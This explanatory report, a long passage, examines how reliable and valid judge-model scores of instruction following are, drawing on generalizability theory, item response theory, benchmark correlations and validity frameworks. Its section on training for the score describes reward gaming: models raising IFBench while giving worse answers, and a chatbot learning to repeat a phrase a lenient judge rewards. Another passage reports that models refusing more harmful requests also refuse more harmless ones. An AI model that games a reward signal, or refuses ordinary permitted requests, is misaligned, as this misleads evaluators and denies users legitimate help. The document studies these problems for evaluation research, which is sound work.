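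Kishore had also built a bias toward longer messages into the simulated judges, and none of these checks detected it. The average score over three judges and four wordings correlated 0.88 with the average human rating. It had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.72 with individual raters, which was 0.09 higher than the raters' kappa with each other, and it passed all the usual thresholds for essay scoring. The bias appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human average from the judge average and compared the difference with length. Each additional 9.5 words raised the judges' score by 0.23 points relative to the human average, so eight extra words would raise it by about as much as the chatbot's whole improvement. Because all the judges shared the bias, the analysis treated it as a real difference between responses, which raised the reliability coefficient.

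### Components in real ratings

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the method to 120 Chinese texts by 30 students, each of whom wrote two stories and two emails. Seven language models and two trained people rated every text. With the writing task held fixed, the coefficient for a single language model was 0.54 for stories and 0.65 for emails. Counting the choice of task as error lowered these to 0.39 and 0.29. The coefficient for a single human rater also fell, from 0.75 to 0.57 for stories and from 0.85 to 0.54 for emails. Even for trained people, agreement on one task overstated how well a score would carry over to another. The sample was small, and the models, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

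Adding raters didn't always make the scores more reliable. For emails, one person and one language model gave more reliable scores than one person and two language models, because a plain average of all three gives the language models, the less reliable raters, two-thirds of the weight.

Extra runs of the same judge help as little in practice as in the simulation. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3 1.7B judge the pairs in LLMBar, its accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with a majority vote over three runs and 48.2% over five. Errors by the same Qwen3 judge in different runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first.

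The effect of wording varies more between studies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models decide whether 141 responses were safe, using five wordings. Differences in the judges' harshness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the overall safety rate, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, but its differing effects on the judges accounted for 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and running everything eight times would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Messing works for MLCommons, the organization that publishes this safety test.

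*Behind Aggregate Scores* found larger effects of the judge instruction. GPT-4.1 compared the same two systems' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight instructions, and the study repeated each instruction unchanged at temperature 0 to measure the noise between runs. Repeating the default instruction changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9%, which was 6.7 percentage points more than the average change from repeating either of these two instructions. The overall score, however, moved by only half a point. Asking for the verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4.1 points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

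The two studies' results probably differ because they varied different things. Messing changed the wording but kept the task, rubric and answer format the same. An instruction that ranks accuracy above helpfulness changes the criteria, which makes it a different test by Kishore's standard. A developer can therefore expect small effects from rephrasing a judge instruction and possibly large ones from changing its content.

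Adding test prompts can make a confidence interval less trustworthy if the interval doesn't account for the choice of judge. Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge model and one wording on records of people's votes between chatbots. The target was the average result over three judges and five wordings. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained this average about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from one judge and one wording.

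### The limit on a single judge

Most of the judge error that Messing measured was harshness, which cancels when the same judge scores both systems being compared. Messing's analysis had no component for a judge model's tendency to favor particular systems. Anand measured that tendency by treating differences between systems, rather than between responses, as what the scores should measure. The study covered 42 systems (14 models in three configurations each). Nine judge models scored the systems' responses to four sets of test prompts three times, on a scale from 0 to 5, for about 350,000 judgments.

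For a system's average over P test prompts, J judges and R runs, the error that affects comparisons is

V(error) = V(system × prompt)/P + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × prompt × judge)/(PJ) + V(noise)/(PJR).

Reliability is V(systems) / [V(systems) + V(error)]. As P grows, every term with P in its denominator shrinks toward zero, which leaves only V(system × judge)/J. With one judge, reliability can therefore never exceed

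V(systems) / [V(systems) + V(system × judge)].

If a judge model gives one system higher scores because of its style, averaging over more prompts will not remove that bias, so there is a cap on how much reliability can be gained by adding prompts. Anand acknowledges that the algebra is standard in generalizability theory; the new contribution is measuring where the cap lies.

| Test prompts | Cap, nine judges | Cap, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.8, six-judge panel |
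|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests to chatbots) | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of judges needed assume 30 test prompts and three runs. The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another reached through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main result, since nobody would choose the other three. With those six, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets, given enough prompts. On the fourth, MT-Bench, the estimated cap is 0.002 below that level, but it could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.87. Some cap follows from the algebra, but its height depends on which judges a developer is willing to consider.

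The nine-judge cap also depends on which systems are compared. Much of the variation between Anand's systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. When the aim was to tell the 14 models apart rather than the individual systems, the cap on MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

Human raters have the same limitation. On one quality in the SummEval summaries, Anand found that the interaction between systems and raters was 0.07 to 0.13 times the real variation between systems for judge models, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. This caps reliability at about 0.88 to 0.93 with one judge model, 0.75 with one expert and 0.60 with one crowd worker. Greater reliability didn't bring much greater accuracy. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering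 of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### The smallest gap one judge can detect

Anand also calculated minimum detectable differences that allow for the choice of judge. With 30 prompts, one judge and one run, these differences were 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on Anand's own set. With unlimited prompts, they would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points. Margins of error based only on prompt sampling were 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

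Anand counts a gap as detectable at 1.96 standard errors, so a test would miss a true gap of that size half the time. At the 80% power used earlier to plan for the chatbot's gap of 0.2, the detectable gap for MT-Bench would be 0.90. But the calculation uses the nine-judge panel, and six current judges would probably give smaller detectable gaps.

Published improvements are often smaller than any of these differences. Across 60 improvements that Anand collected from papers and converted to the 0–5 scale, the median was 0.28 points. All 17 on MT-Bench were below 0.54, the minimum for its full set of 80 prompts, and their median was 0.17. This suggests that another judge could easily have reversed many of the improvements. They may still be real, since a test can miss a real improvement and the papers used other judges and instructions.

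The chatbot's gap of 0.2 is also below all the figures, but the figures may not apply to it. Two versions of one chatbot are more alike than Anand's systems, so a judge model is less likely to favor one version's style. The developer can check whether the figures apply only by scoring both versions with several judges.

### What a different scoring method changes

Changing the scoring method made as much difference as adding judges. Anand's scores came from a general rubric, so the study rescored MT-Bench responses with the benchmark's own judge instruction, 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges common to both methods, the cap rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3. The study made all three changes at once, so it can't separate their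 effects. Reference answers seem a likely cause of the improvement, but they would be hard to write for warmth.

Estimates of how many prompts are needed are unstable when the target is close to the cap. Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the cap with MT-Bench's own method was 0.804, and one judge would have needed 860 prompts to reach 0.8. After the matching, one judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of prompts. The trade-off between judges and prompts is more stable at a target of 0.75, where two judges with 30 prompts do as well as one judge with 77.

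Comparing responses directly nearly removed the cap. Four judge models compared responses from 12 systems with GPT-4o mini's on 24 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. On the 11 systems with complete data, the cap for one judge was 0.986, and 0.954 to 0.974 after Anand dropped the oldest models. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, which is larger than the median of 53 published improvements in win rate (7.0 points).

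One judge can miss small gaps between systems even when the cap is near 1. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, so they were easy to tell apart. With one judge, both orders and 500 prompts, the minimum detectable difference was still 10.1 points, and 37 of the 53 published improvements were below the minimum for a benchmark's usual number of prompts. The study's variance components suggest that most of the 10.1 points comes from using one judge, although Anand attributes the result to the small size of the improvements and not to the judge. The interaction between systems and judges was 0.0011, which gives a minimum of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 points, even with unlimited prompts. A second judge lowers the 10.1 points to 7.5. The interaction is only a rough estimate because the study had so few systems and judges.

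### What papers disclose

Readers of most published comparisons can't make these calculations. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 that might use judge models, found 628, and used a language model to examine a random sample of about half. Of the 227 sampled papers that compared systems with a judge model, 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of test prompts. Only 46% reported any uncertainty, 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled the order of the responses. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers gave the same answers 88% of the time.

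Anand's study has one author and covers mostly general chat requests. The six current judges come from two companies, and the Arena-Hard results rest on 17 prompts. Anand's own set is the closest to instruction following. It drew on a pool where about half of the prompts had constraints, such as a format or length rule. Longer responses didn't score higher on that set, whereas length and score correlated at 0.21 to 0.25 on the public sets. That set's cap of 0.929 is encouraging for tests of this kind, but Anand kept only prompts on which systems differed widely, and ordinary instructions would separate them less.

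### Coefficients that need only one judge

A developer with one judge model, one wording and one run can't estimate any component of error due to the judge, because nothing about the judge varied. Some reliability coefficients can be computed from that one set of verdicts, but they can miss the judge's errors. In Zhu's study of science answers, the internal-consistency coefficient was about 0.52 for both the judge model's verdicts and the error-free ones.

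The coefficient divides the variation among responses, criteria and a remainder. The judge's errors can add to all three, and the coefficient does not separate them out. In Zhu's simulations, two judges had almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, although one made twice as many errors but scored more varied answers. The near-match in the real data was partly luck. The same number of errors made at random would have lowered the coefficient to 0.470 on average, but the judge model's errors tended to fall in the same responses, which made its verdicts more consistent with each other and raised the coefficient again.

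Coefficients from generalizability theory can mislead in the same way. One coefficient, meant for pass marks, was 0.600 for the judge model at a pass mark of five criteria out of ten. The judge's pass or fail decision was right for 92.8% of the answers, so a reader who took the coefficient for the share of correct decisions could underestimate the judge's accuracy. The coefficient was even lower on the error-free verdicts, at 0.543. Zhu suggests calculating any such coefficient on correct labels as well. If the two values are close, the coefficient doesn't describe the judge.

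### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from exams, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions from the same answers. Choi and colleagues treated responses as the students and wordings of the judge instruction as the questions. Their graded response model gives each wording its own thresholds and sharpness, but assumes that a response's underlying quality doesn't depend on the wording. They used the original instruction and three light edits, which added typing errors, added line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms.

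For each judge model they calculated

marginal reliability = V(estimated quality) / [V(estimated quality) + average squared uncertainty of the estimates].

A second statistic measures whether responses given the same rating are equally similar in quality under every wording. It detects wordings that make the rating levels less distinct, but not ones that only make the ratings harsher. If a rewording lowered every rating by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together, so the statistic would not change. None of the seven judge models met the standard for both statistics on every quality tested.

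Choi and colleagues set the minimum acceptable marginal reliability at 0.7 and take a low value to mean that the model can't judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the responses differ. If all 80 of the chatbot's replies were about equally warm, V(estimated quality) would be small, and even an excellent judge's reliability would fall below 0.7.

The study's results support the objection. GPT-4o's marginal reliability was 0.92 for the relevance of summaries but 0.48 for whether dialogue was understandable. That was a yes-or-no rating, and all seven judge models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on it. For the naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the scale changed from three levels to five. A lack of capability can't explain that rise, because the same model rated the same dialogues.

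Comparing judge models on the same responses is more defensible. For helpfulness, reliability was 0.84 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.67 with GPT-4o mini, and differences between the responses can't explain that gap. The gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o is more accurate, because consistent errors can also raise reliability.

A related method, many-facet Rasch measurement, gives every judge its own harshness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) states the model for summaries rated on several qualities:

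log(probability of the next level up / probability of this level) = quality of the summary − harshness of the judge − harshness of the quality being rated − threshold between the levels.

All the terms are on one scale, so a developer can adjust ratings for a harsh judge even when judges scored different sets of replies, as long as the sets overlap enough. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted such models to hate speech ratings from nine language models. The language models differed from human raters in harshness, in how they used the scale, and in how the order of the questions affected their ratings.

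### Which design answers which question

| Question | What to vary or collect | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat its verdicts? | Several runs, with everything else fixed | Agreement between runs |
| Does the wording matter? | Six to ten equivalent judge instructions | Components for wording and its interactions |
| Would another judge prefer the other system? | Several judges scoring both systems on the same prompts | The gap under each judge, or the system × judge component |
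| Which judges are harsh? | Several judges scoring overlapping sets of replies | Harshness in a many-facet Rasch model |
| How often is the judge wrong? | Human labels on each criterion | False acceptance and false rejection rates |
| Do the criteria rank these replies consistently? | One set of verdicts | Internal consistency |

A developer comparing only two versions of the chatbot doesn't need a full set of components. Suppose five judge models rate the same 80 replies and the new version's lead is 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05. The average lead is 0.17. If the judges are treated as a sample of possible judges, the 95% interval is about 0.00 to 0.34, using the larger multiplier of 2.78 for a sample of five. This interval is still too narrow, because all five judges rated replies to the same 40 prompts. To include both sources of error, the developer can repeatedly draw random sets of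 prompts and judges from those in the test, recalculate the average lead each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

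## Whether the scores measure instruction following

If the new version of the chatbot still leads after the developer has accounted for the choice of prompts and judge models, it will probably lead again in a similar test. But in the release notes, the developer makes the broader claim that the new version follows instructions better, including outside the test.

### A chain of four inferences

Under Michael Kane's approach to validity, from the early 1990s, the claim that these scores measure instruction following is a series of inferences, each resting on assumptions that need their own evidence.

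| Link | What the developer assumes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From the replies to the score | The ratings reflect warmth, length and lists, and not polish | Human labels on each criterion, and edits that break one constraint at a time |
| From the score to the expected score on similar prompts | The gap of 0.2 would recur with other messages, replies and judge models | An interval that covers all three |
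| From the expected score to behavior in use | The version that scores higher also obeys better with real customers and other instructions | Labels on a sample of live replies, and tests with new instructions |
| From behavior to a decision | Replacing the old version does more good than harm | Complaints, repeat contacts and solved problems under each version |

Strong evidence for one link can't make up for the failure of another. For example, adding test prompts narrows the interval in the second link but provides no evidence for the third.

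The third link is the weakest in the chatbot's case. The 40 test prompts contain different customer messages but only one standing instruction. Testing another thousand messages wouldn't show whether the new version is better at writing valid JSON or answering in formal French. To support the general claim, the developer would have to test many instructions and treat all the replies under each instruction as a single cluster. Alternatively, the developer could claim only that the new version keeps to the chatbot's standing instruction better, which requires no evidence about other instructions.

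### What benchmark papers offer

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to assess how well benchmark papers support their claims. They started with 46,114 conference papers and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and expert reviewers chose the final set. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52, so the review's percentages are approximate.

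Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, although 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer gave evidence to support their choice of tasks or the conclusions they drew from the scores. Few tested differences statistically, only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined set, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 35.2% compared their results with those from another benchmark that measures a similar quality, and 31.2% compared them with results from a more realistic setting.

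The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the quality and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that quality and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for test material leaking into training data.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyze the errors that models make.
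8. Justify the test's validity.

Two recommendations from Bean and colleagues are the most relevant to instruction following. They advise measuring each part of a composite quality separately, which for instruction following would mean separate scores for qualities such as length, format and tone. To keep instruction following from affecting scores on tests of other abilities, they suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

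*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this contamination. In a reading test called bAbI, models are instructed to respond with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions used in the study is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instruction gets these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models in the study scored zero on all of them.

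### Whether different tests agree

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same quality convergent evidence, and weaker correlations between tests of different qualities discriminant evidence. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both at once by measuring several qualities with several methods. Suppose the judge model and customers both rate the chatbot's replies for warmth and brevity. The judge's warmth ratings should correlate more strongly with the customers' warmth ratings than with the judge's own brevity ratings. If they don't, the ratings depend more on the rater than on the quality being rated.

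*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough version of this test. Its benchmark has 7,344 translation requests with constraints such as using a given glossary, preserving a file's structure or writing in a certain register. Programs check most constraints, and a judge model rates style and use of context. A separate automatic metric, xCOMET, scores translation quality. The paper also reports IFEval and IFBench scores for the 15 models tested. The table shows rank correlations across these models. The correlations with translation quality, and the one between IFEval and IFBench, are calculated from the published scores.

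| | Instruction following in translation | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.92 | | |
| IFBench | 0.87 | 0.91 | |
| Translation quality | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The three tests of instruction following correlate with each other at 0.90 on average, but they correlate almost as highly with translation quality, at an average of 0.88. The highest correlation in the table is between scores for two different qualities, partly because both scores come from the same responses. These correlations therefore don't show that the three tests share anything beyond what makes a model good in general.

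The tests may well agree because they all track model size. The five Qwen3.5 models in the set, with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, rank in order of size on every test, so their scores on any two tests have a rank correlation of 1. Among the eight best models, which are closer in ability, instruction following in translation correlated at only about 0.65 with IFEval and 0.55 with IFBench. Sun and colleagues conclude that general rankings are a poor guide to performance in translation. With eight models, however, a rank correlation below about 0.74 can't be distinguished from zero, and comparing only similar models lowers any correlation. There is too little data to show whether the tests agree among strong models.

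*Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests whether models can follow instructions that go against habits they learned in training, ranks models differently from IFEval. Neither test is necessarily at fault, because counting words and overriding a habit may be different abilities, even though both are called instruction following.

Desai and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks, none of which measured instruction following. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. Benchmarks of refusal often correlated weakly with each other, as did benchmarks of bias. The benchmarks clearly separated one pair of qualities, refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusal. Scores for the two moved in opposite directions, because models that refused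 more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

They also found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used a judge model predicted their similarity better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. This suggests that two judge-scored tests of instruction following could agree because of the judging. The finding is not secure, because nearly all the judge-scored tests in that comparison seem to have been refusal tests, which makes the effects of scoring method and subject hard to separate. The clearest evidence for an effect of scoring method is a single multiple-choice refusal test, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of judge-scored refusal tests.

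### General ability and model size

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden qualities that could explain the correlations among many scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one general factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such a factor largely reflects model size. The data came from a public leaderboard that tested thousands of open models on six benchmarks, including IFEval. Kearns analyzed only 19 reasoning tasks from another of the six, BIG-Bench Hard, so the study doesn't show how instruction following relates to the factor. Across 4,395 models, the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from size,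 the correlation was still 0.48, so size explains part of what the tasks share but not most of it.

A standard factor analysis of these tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns then assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, leveling off near the chance rate and near 100%, and let a language model's size influence its hidden abilities. This analysis replaced the dominant factor with three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the change to separating size from ability. But using the S-shaped curve without information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change. Whether a general factor appears can therefore depend on the shape a researcher assumes for the scores.

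Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) included IFEval among the 12 benchmarks in *Sloth*. Their statistical model predicts a language model's score on each benchmark from a few hidden skills. Each skill depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and an efficiency that differs between model families. When they used three skills, one covered mathematics and reasoning, another covered common-sense knowledge, and IFEval loaded heavily on the third, which they named instruction following.

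The best support for calling the third skill "instruction following" comes from instruction tuning, which is further training to respond to requests. Instruction tuning strongly raised this skill in every model family plotted, while its effects on the other two skills were mixed. This is better evidence than a correlation because the training was meant to improve this skill and affected its score more than the others.

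The separation between instruction following and other skills depends on assuming three skills. With two, instruction following merged with the others, and with four, the interpretation no longer held. Maia Polo and colleagues chose three because that version predicted scores best. IFEval was also the only instruction-following test among the 12, so the third skill may be little more than the ability to pass IFEval. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning is an easy test, because the earlier versions had no special training to follow requests. It doesn't show that IFEval can distinguish between two tuned chatbots.

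The developer can avoid the problem of size by looking at how scores change between the two versions of the chatbot, which share an underlying model. The developer could give both versions a second test of instruction following and a test that the update shouldn't affect, such as arithmetic. If the new version scores higher on both instruction tests but not on arithmetic, it has probably become better at following instructions. If it scores higher on all three, the update may have improved the chatbot generally.

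### From test prompts to customers

Benchmark prompts rarely come from the people who will use the system. IFEval adds random constraints to simple requests. Sun and colleagues based their combinations of constraints on work such as translating games and marketing copy. This is closer to real use, but a language model wrote the items and linguists then reviewed them. Both methods let the builders control what the test covers, but they don't show how often users ask for each kind of constraint. The builders' choices therefore determine how much each kind counts in the average score.

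Scoring can widen the gap between a test and actual use. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a degenerate strategy that meets some formatting constraints without answering adequately can score 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a 2019 model not trained to follow requests, scores 19.72. A model that scores in the bottom fifth of the scale may therefore have no understanding of the request.

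Few studies relate instruction-following scores to user outcomes, such as satisfaction or success at a task. The nearest evidence concerns judge models. Wen and colleagues took new instructions from an online chat platform, had a language model write eight responses to each, and asked annotators which constraints each response met. Judge models that did better on the benchmark also tended to be better at picking good responses from the eight, and this correlation was stronger than the one for earlier benchmarks. However, the study measured only compliance as judged by annotators, and no users rated the responses.

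Maia Polo and colleagues used three skills (reasoning, knowledge and instruction following) to predict models' scores on two other tests. Reasoning was by far the most important skill for completing computer code, and a mixture of reasoning and knowledge was important for a test of emotional intelligence. Instruction following had no comparable role in either. Both tests are also benchmarks, not direct measures of usefulness, but the result is a reason not to assume that a higher IFEval score makes a model more useful.

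Evidence for two neighboring links doesn't establish the connection between their ends. Suppose the chatbot's ratings correlate at 0.7 with compliance in live conversations, and compliance correlates at 0.5 with customers' satisfaction. If the ratings relate to satisfaction only through compliance, their correlation with it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If they also pick up something else, the limits are

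0.35 ± √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)],

or anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. A negative correlation could arise if the judge model rewards effusive replies that irritate customers. Only satisfaction data from the same conversations can rule that out.

Collecting such data takes many more customers than a test takes prompts. The developer could assign customers to the two versions at random and count how many have to write again about the same problem. If 30% do so with the old version and the new one lowers this to 28%, detecting the drop with 80% power requires

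2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.02² ≈ 8,070

customers for each version. A company with a busy support line could run that trial in weeks. A researcher without access to a product can't run it at all, which may be one reason why such studies are rare.

### When developers train for the score

The third link can hold when a developer first tests it and then fail once developers train systems to raise the score. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers can overfit to a popular benchmark in good faith, because they keep the methods that work on it.

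Yoon and colleagues' small systems gave worse answers after training on program checks alone, even though their IFBench scores rose. A rubric that covers the whole request should be harder to exploit than a word count, but the judge model that applies it makes errors, and training will reinforce responses that score higher because of them. If a judge accepts any sympathetic phrase as acknowledging a customer's trouble, a chatbot trained on its verdicts can learn to open every reply with the same phrase.

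The way criteria are combined also affects what a model can exploit in training. Sun and colleagues multiply the results of their program checks, so that one failure brings the whole score to zero, because in a plain average good style can make up for a broken file. A translation that fails one of two checks and gets full marks for style and context would score 75% as an average and 0% under their rule. The rule prevents a model from earning reward for a file that fails a check, but the score includes no general check of whether the translation is accurate, so a developer who trained on it alone could get well-formed files with mistranslated sentences.

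A separate quality score makes it possible to look for that. Tencent, where Sun and colleagues work, also built the Hy-MT2 models and trained them with reinforcement learning focused on translation. The table compares two of these models with general models of similar size.

| Model | Instruction following in translation | Translation quality (single-constraint requests) | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
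| Hy-MT2 7B | 83.1 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 71.2 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 37.0 |
| Hy-MT2 A3B | 85.7 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5 A3B | 74.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 38.7 |

The specialized models follow translation instructions much better and also translate better, so there is no sign here that they lost accuracy as they gained compliance. It is unclear whether the gain extends to other instructions, because on IFBench the smaller specialized model has no advantage and the larger one has a big advantage. This comparison is weaker evidence than Yoon and colleagues' experiment because the models in each pair differ in more than their training on translation, and none of them was tested before that training.

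As a precaution, the chatbot's developer can keep at least one measure out of training. A developer who tunes the chatbot on the judge model's ratings can no longer use those ratings to check whether the tuning worked, but can use labels from people who apply a different rubric, as long as the chatbot isn't tuned on those labels too.

### Whether test theory suits language models

Most of these methods come from tests for people, and Kearns gives several good reasons to doubt that they transfer to language models. Companies release the models that did well in their own tests, so published models aren't a fair sample of any population. The population also changes within months. Finally, parameter count, a known design choice that affects nearly every score, has no counterpart in people.

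Lin, in the review of language models in psychology, raises a more basic question about what makes a test valid. According to one influential account, by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, a test is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever takes the test and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Good reliability and the expected correlations don't establish either condition. It is doubtful that anxiety exists in a language model. Instruction following is an easier case because it describes what the responses do and doesn't require inner experience. For example, having fewer than 100 words is a property of the reply, and adding enough words will change the score.

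The claim that the scores measure instruction following in general is also hard to support, because keeping to a word limit, staying warm and resisting a habit may not depend on any single property of a model. Desai and colleagues point to a different kind of measure, the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate with one another. If instruction following is a composite like that, weak correlations among its parts are not a defect, and factor analysis is the wrong tool for judging it. Anyone defending the composite would instead have to explain why it includes these parts and gives them these weights.

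Another response is to set aside what scores mean and require only that they predict something useful. On this view, a developer who can predict complaints from ratings doesn't need a theory of instruction following. A strong argument for this view is that anyone can check a prediction. Kearns compared the two approaches by hiding one reasoning task at a time and predicting the best models' scores on it. Predictions from abilities estimated as test theory recommends, with an allowance for measurement error, had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for abilities from a purely predictive method and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. So test theory did no worse at prediction, but it has yet to show a clear advantage.

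Prediction alone has two weaknesses. It requires outcomes to predict, and researchers have collected few. It also assumes that the future resembles the data, which stops being true when a developer trains on the score, changes the standing instruction or moves the chatbot to a new kind of customer. Someone who knows that the ratings rose because replies became longer can foresee that they will mislead once every reply is near the limit, without having to wait for them to stop predicting complaints.

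How much theory the developer needs therefore depends on the claim, as Lin argues for psychological research. A score that predicts how each version will do with this company's customers is enough to decide which should answer them, and a trial could settle the question without a score. But to tell other companies that the new version follows instructions better, the developer needs a reason to expect the gain to hold for instructions that nobody has tested.
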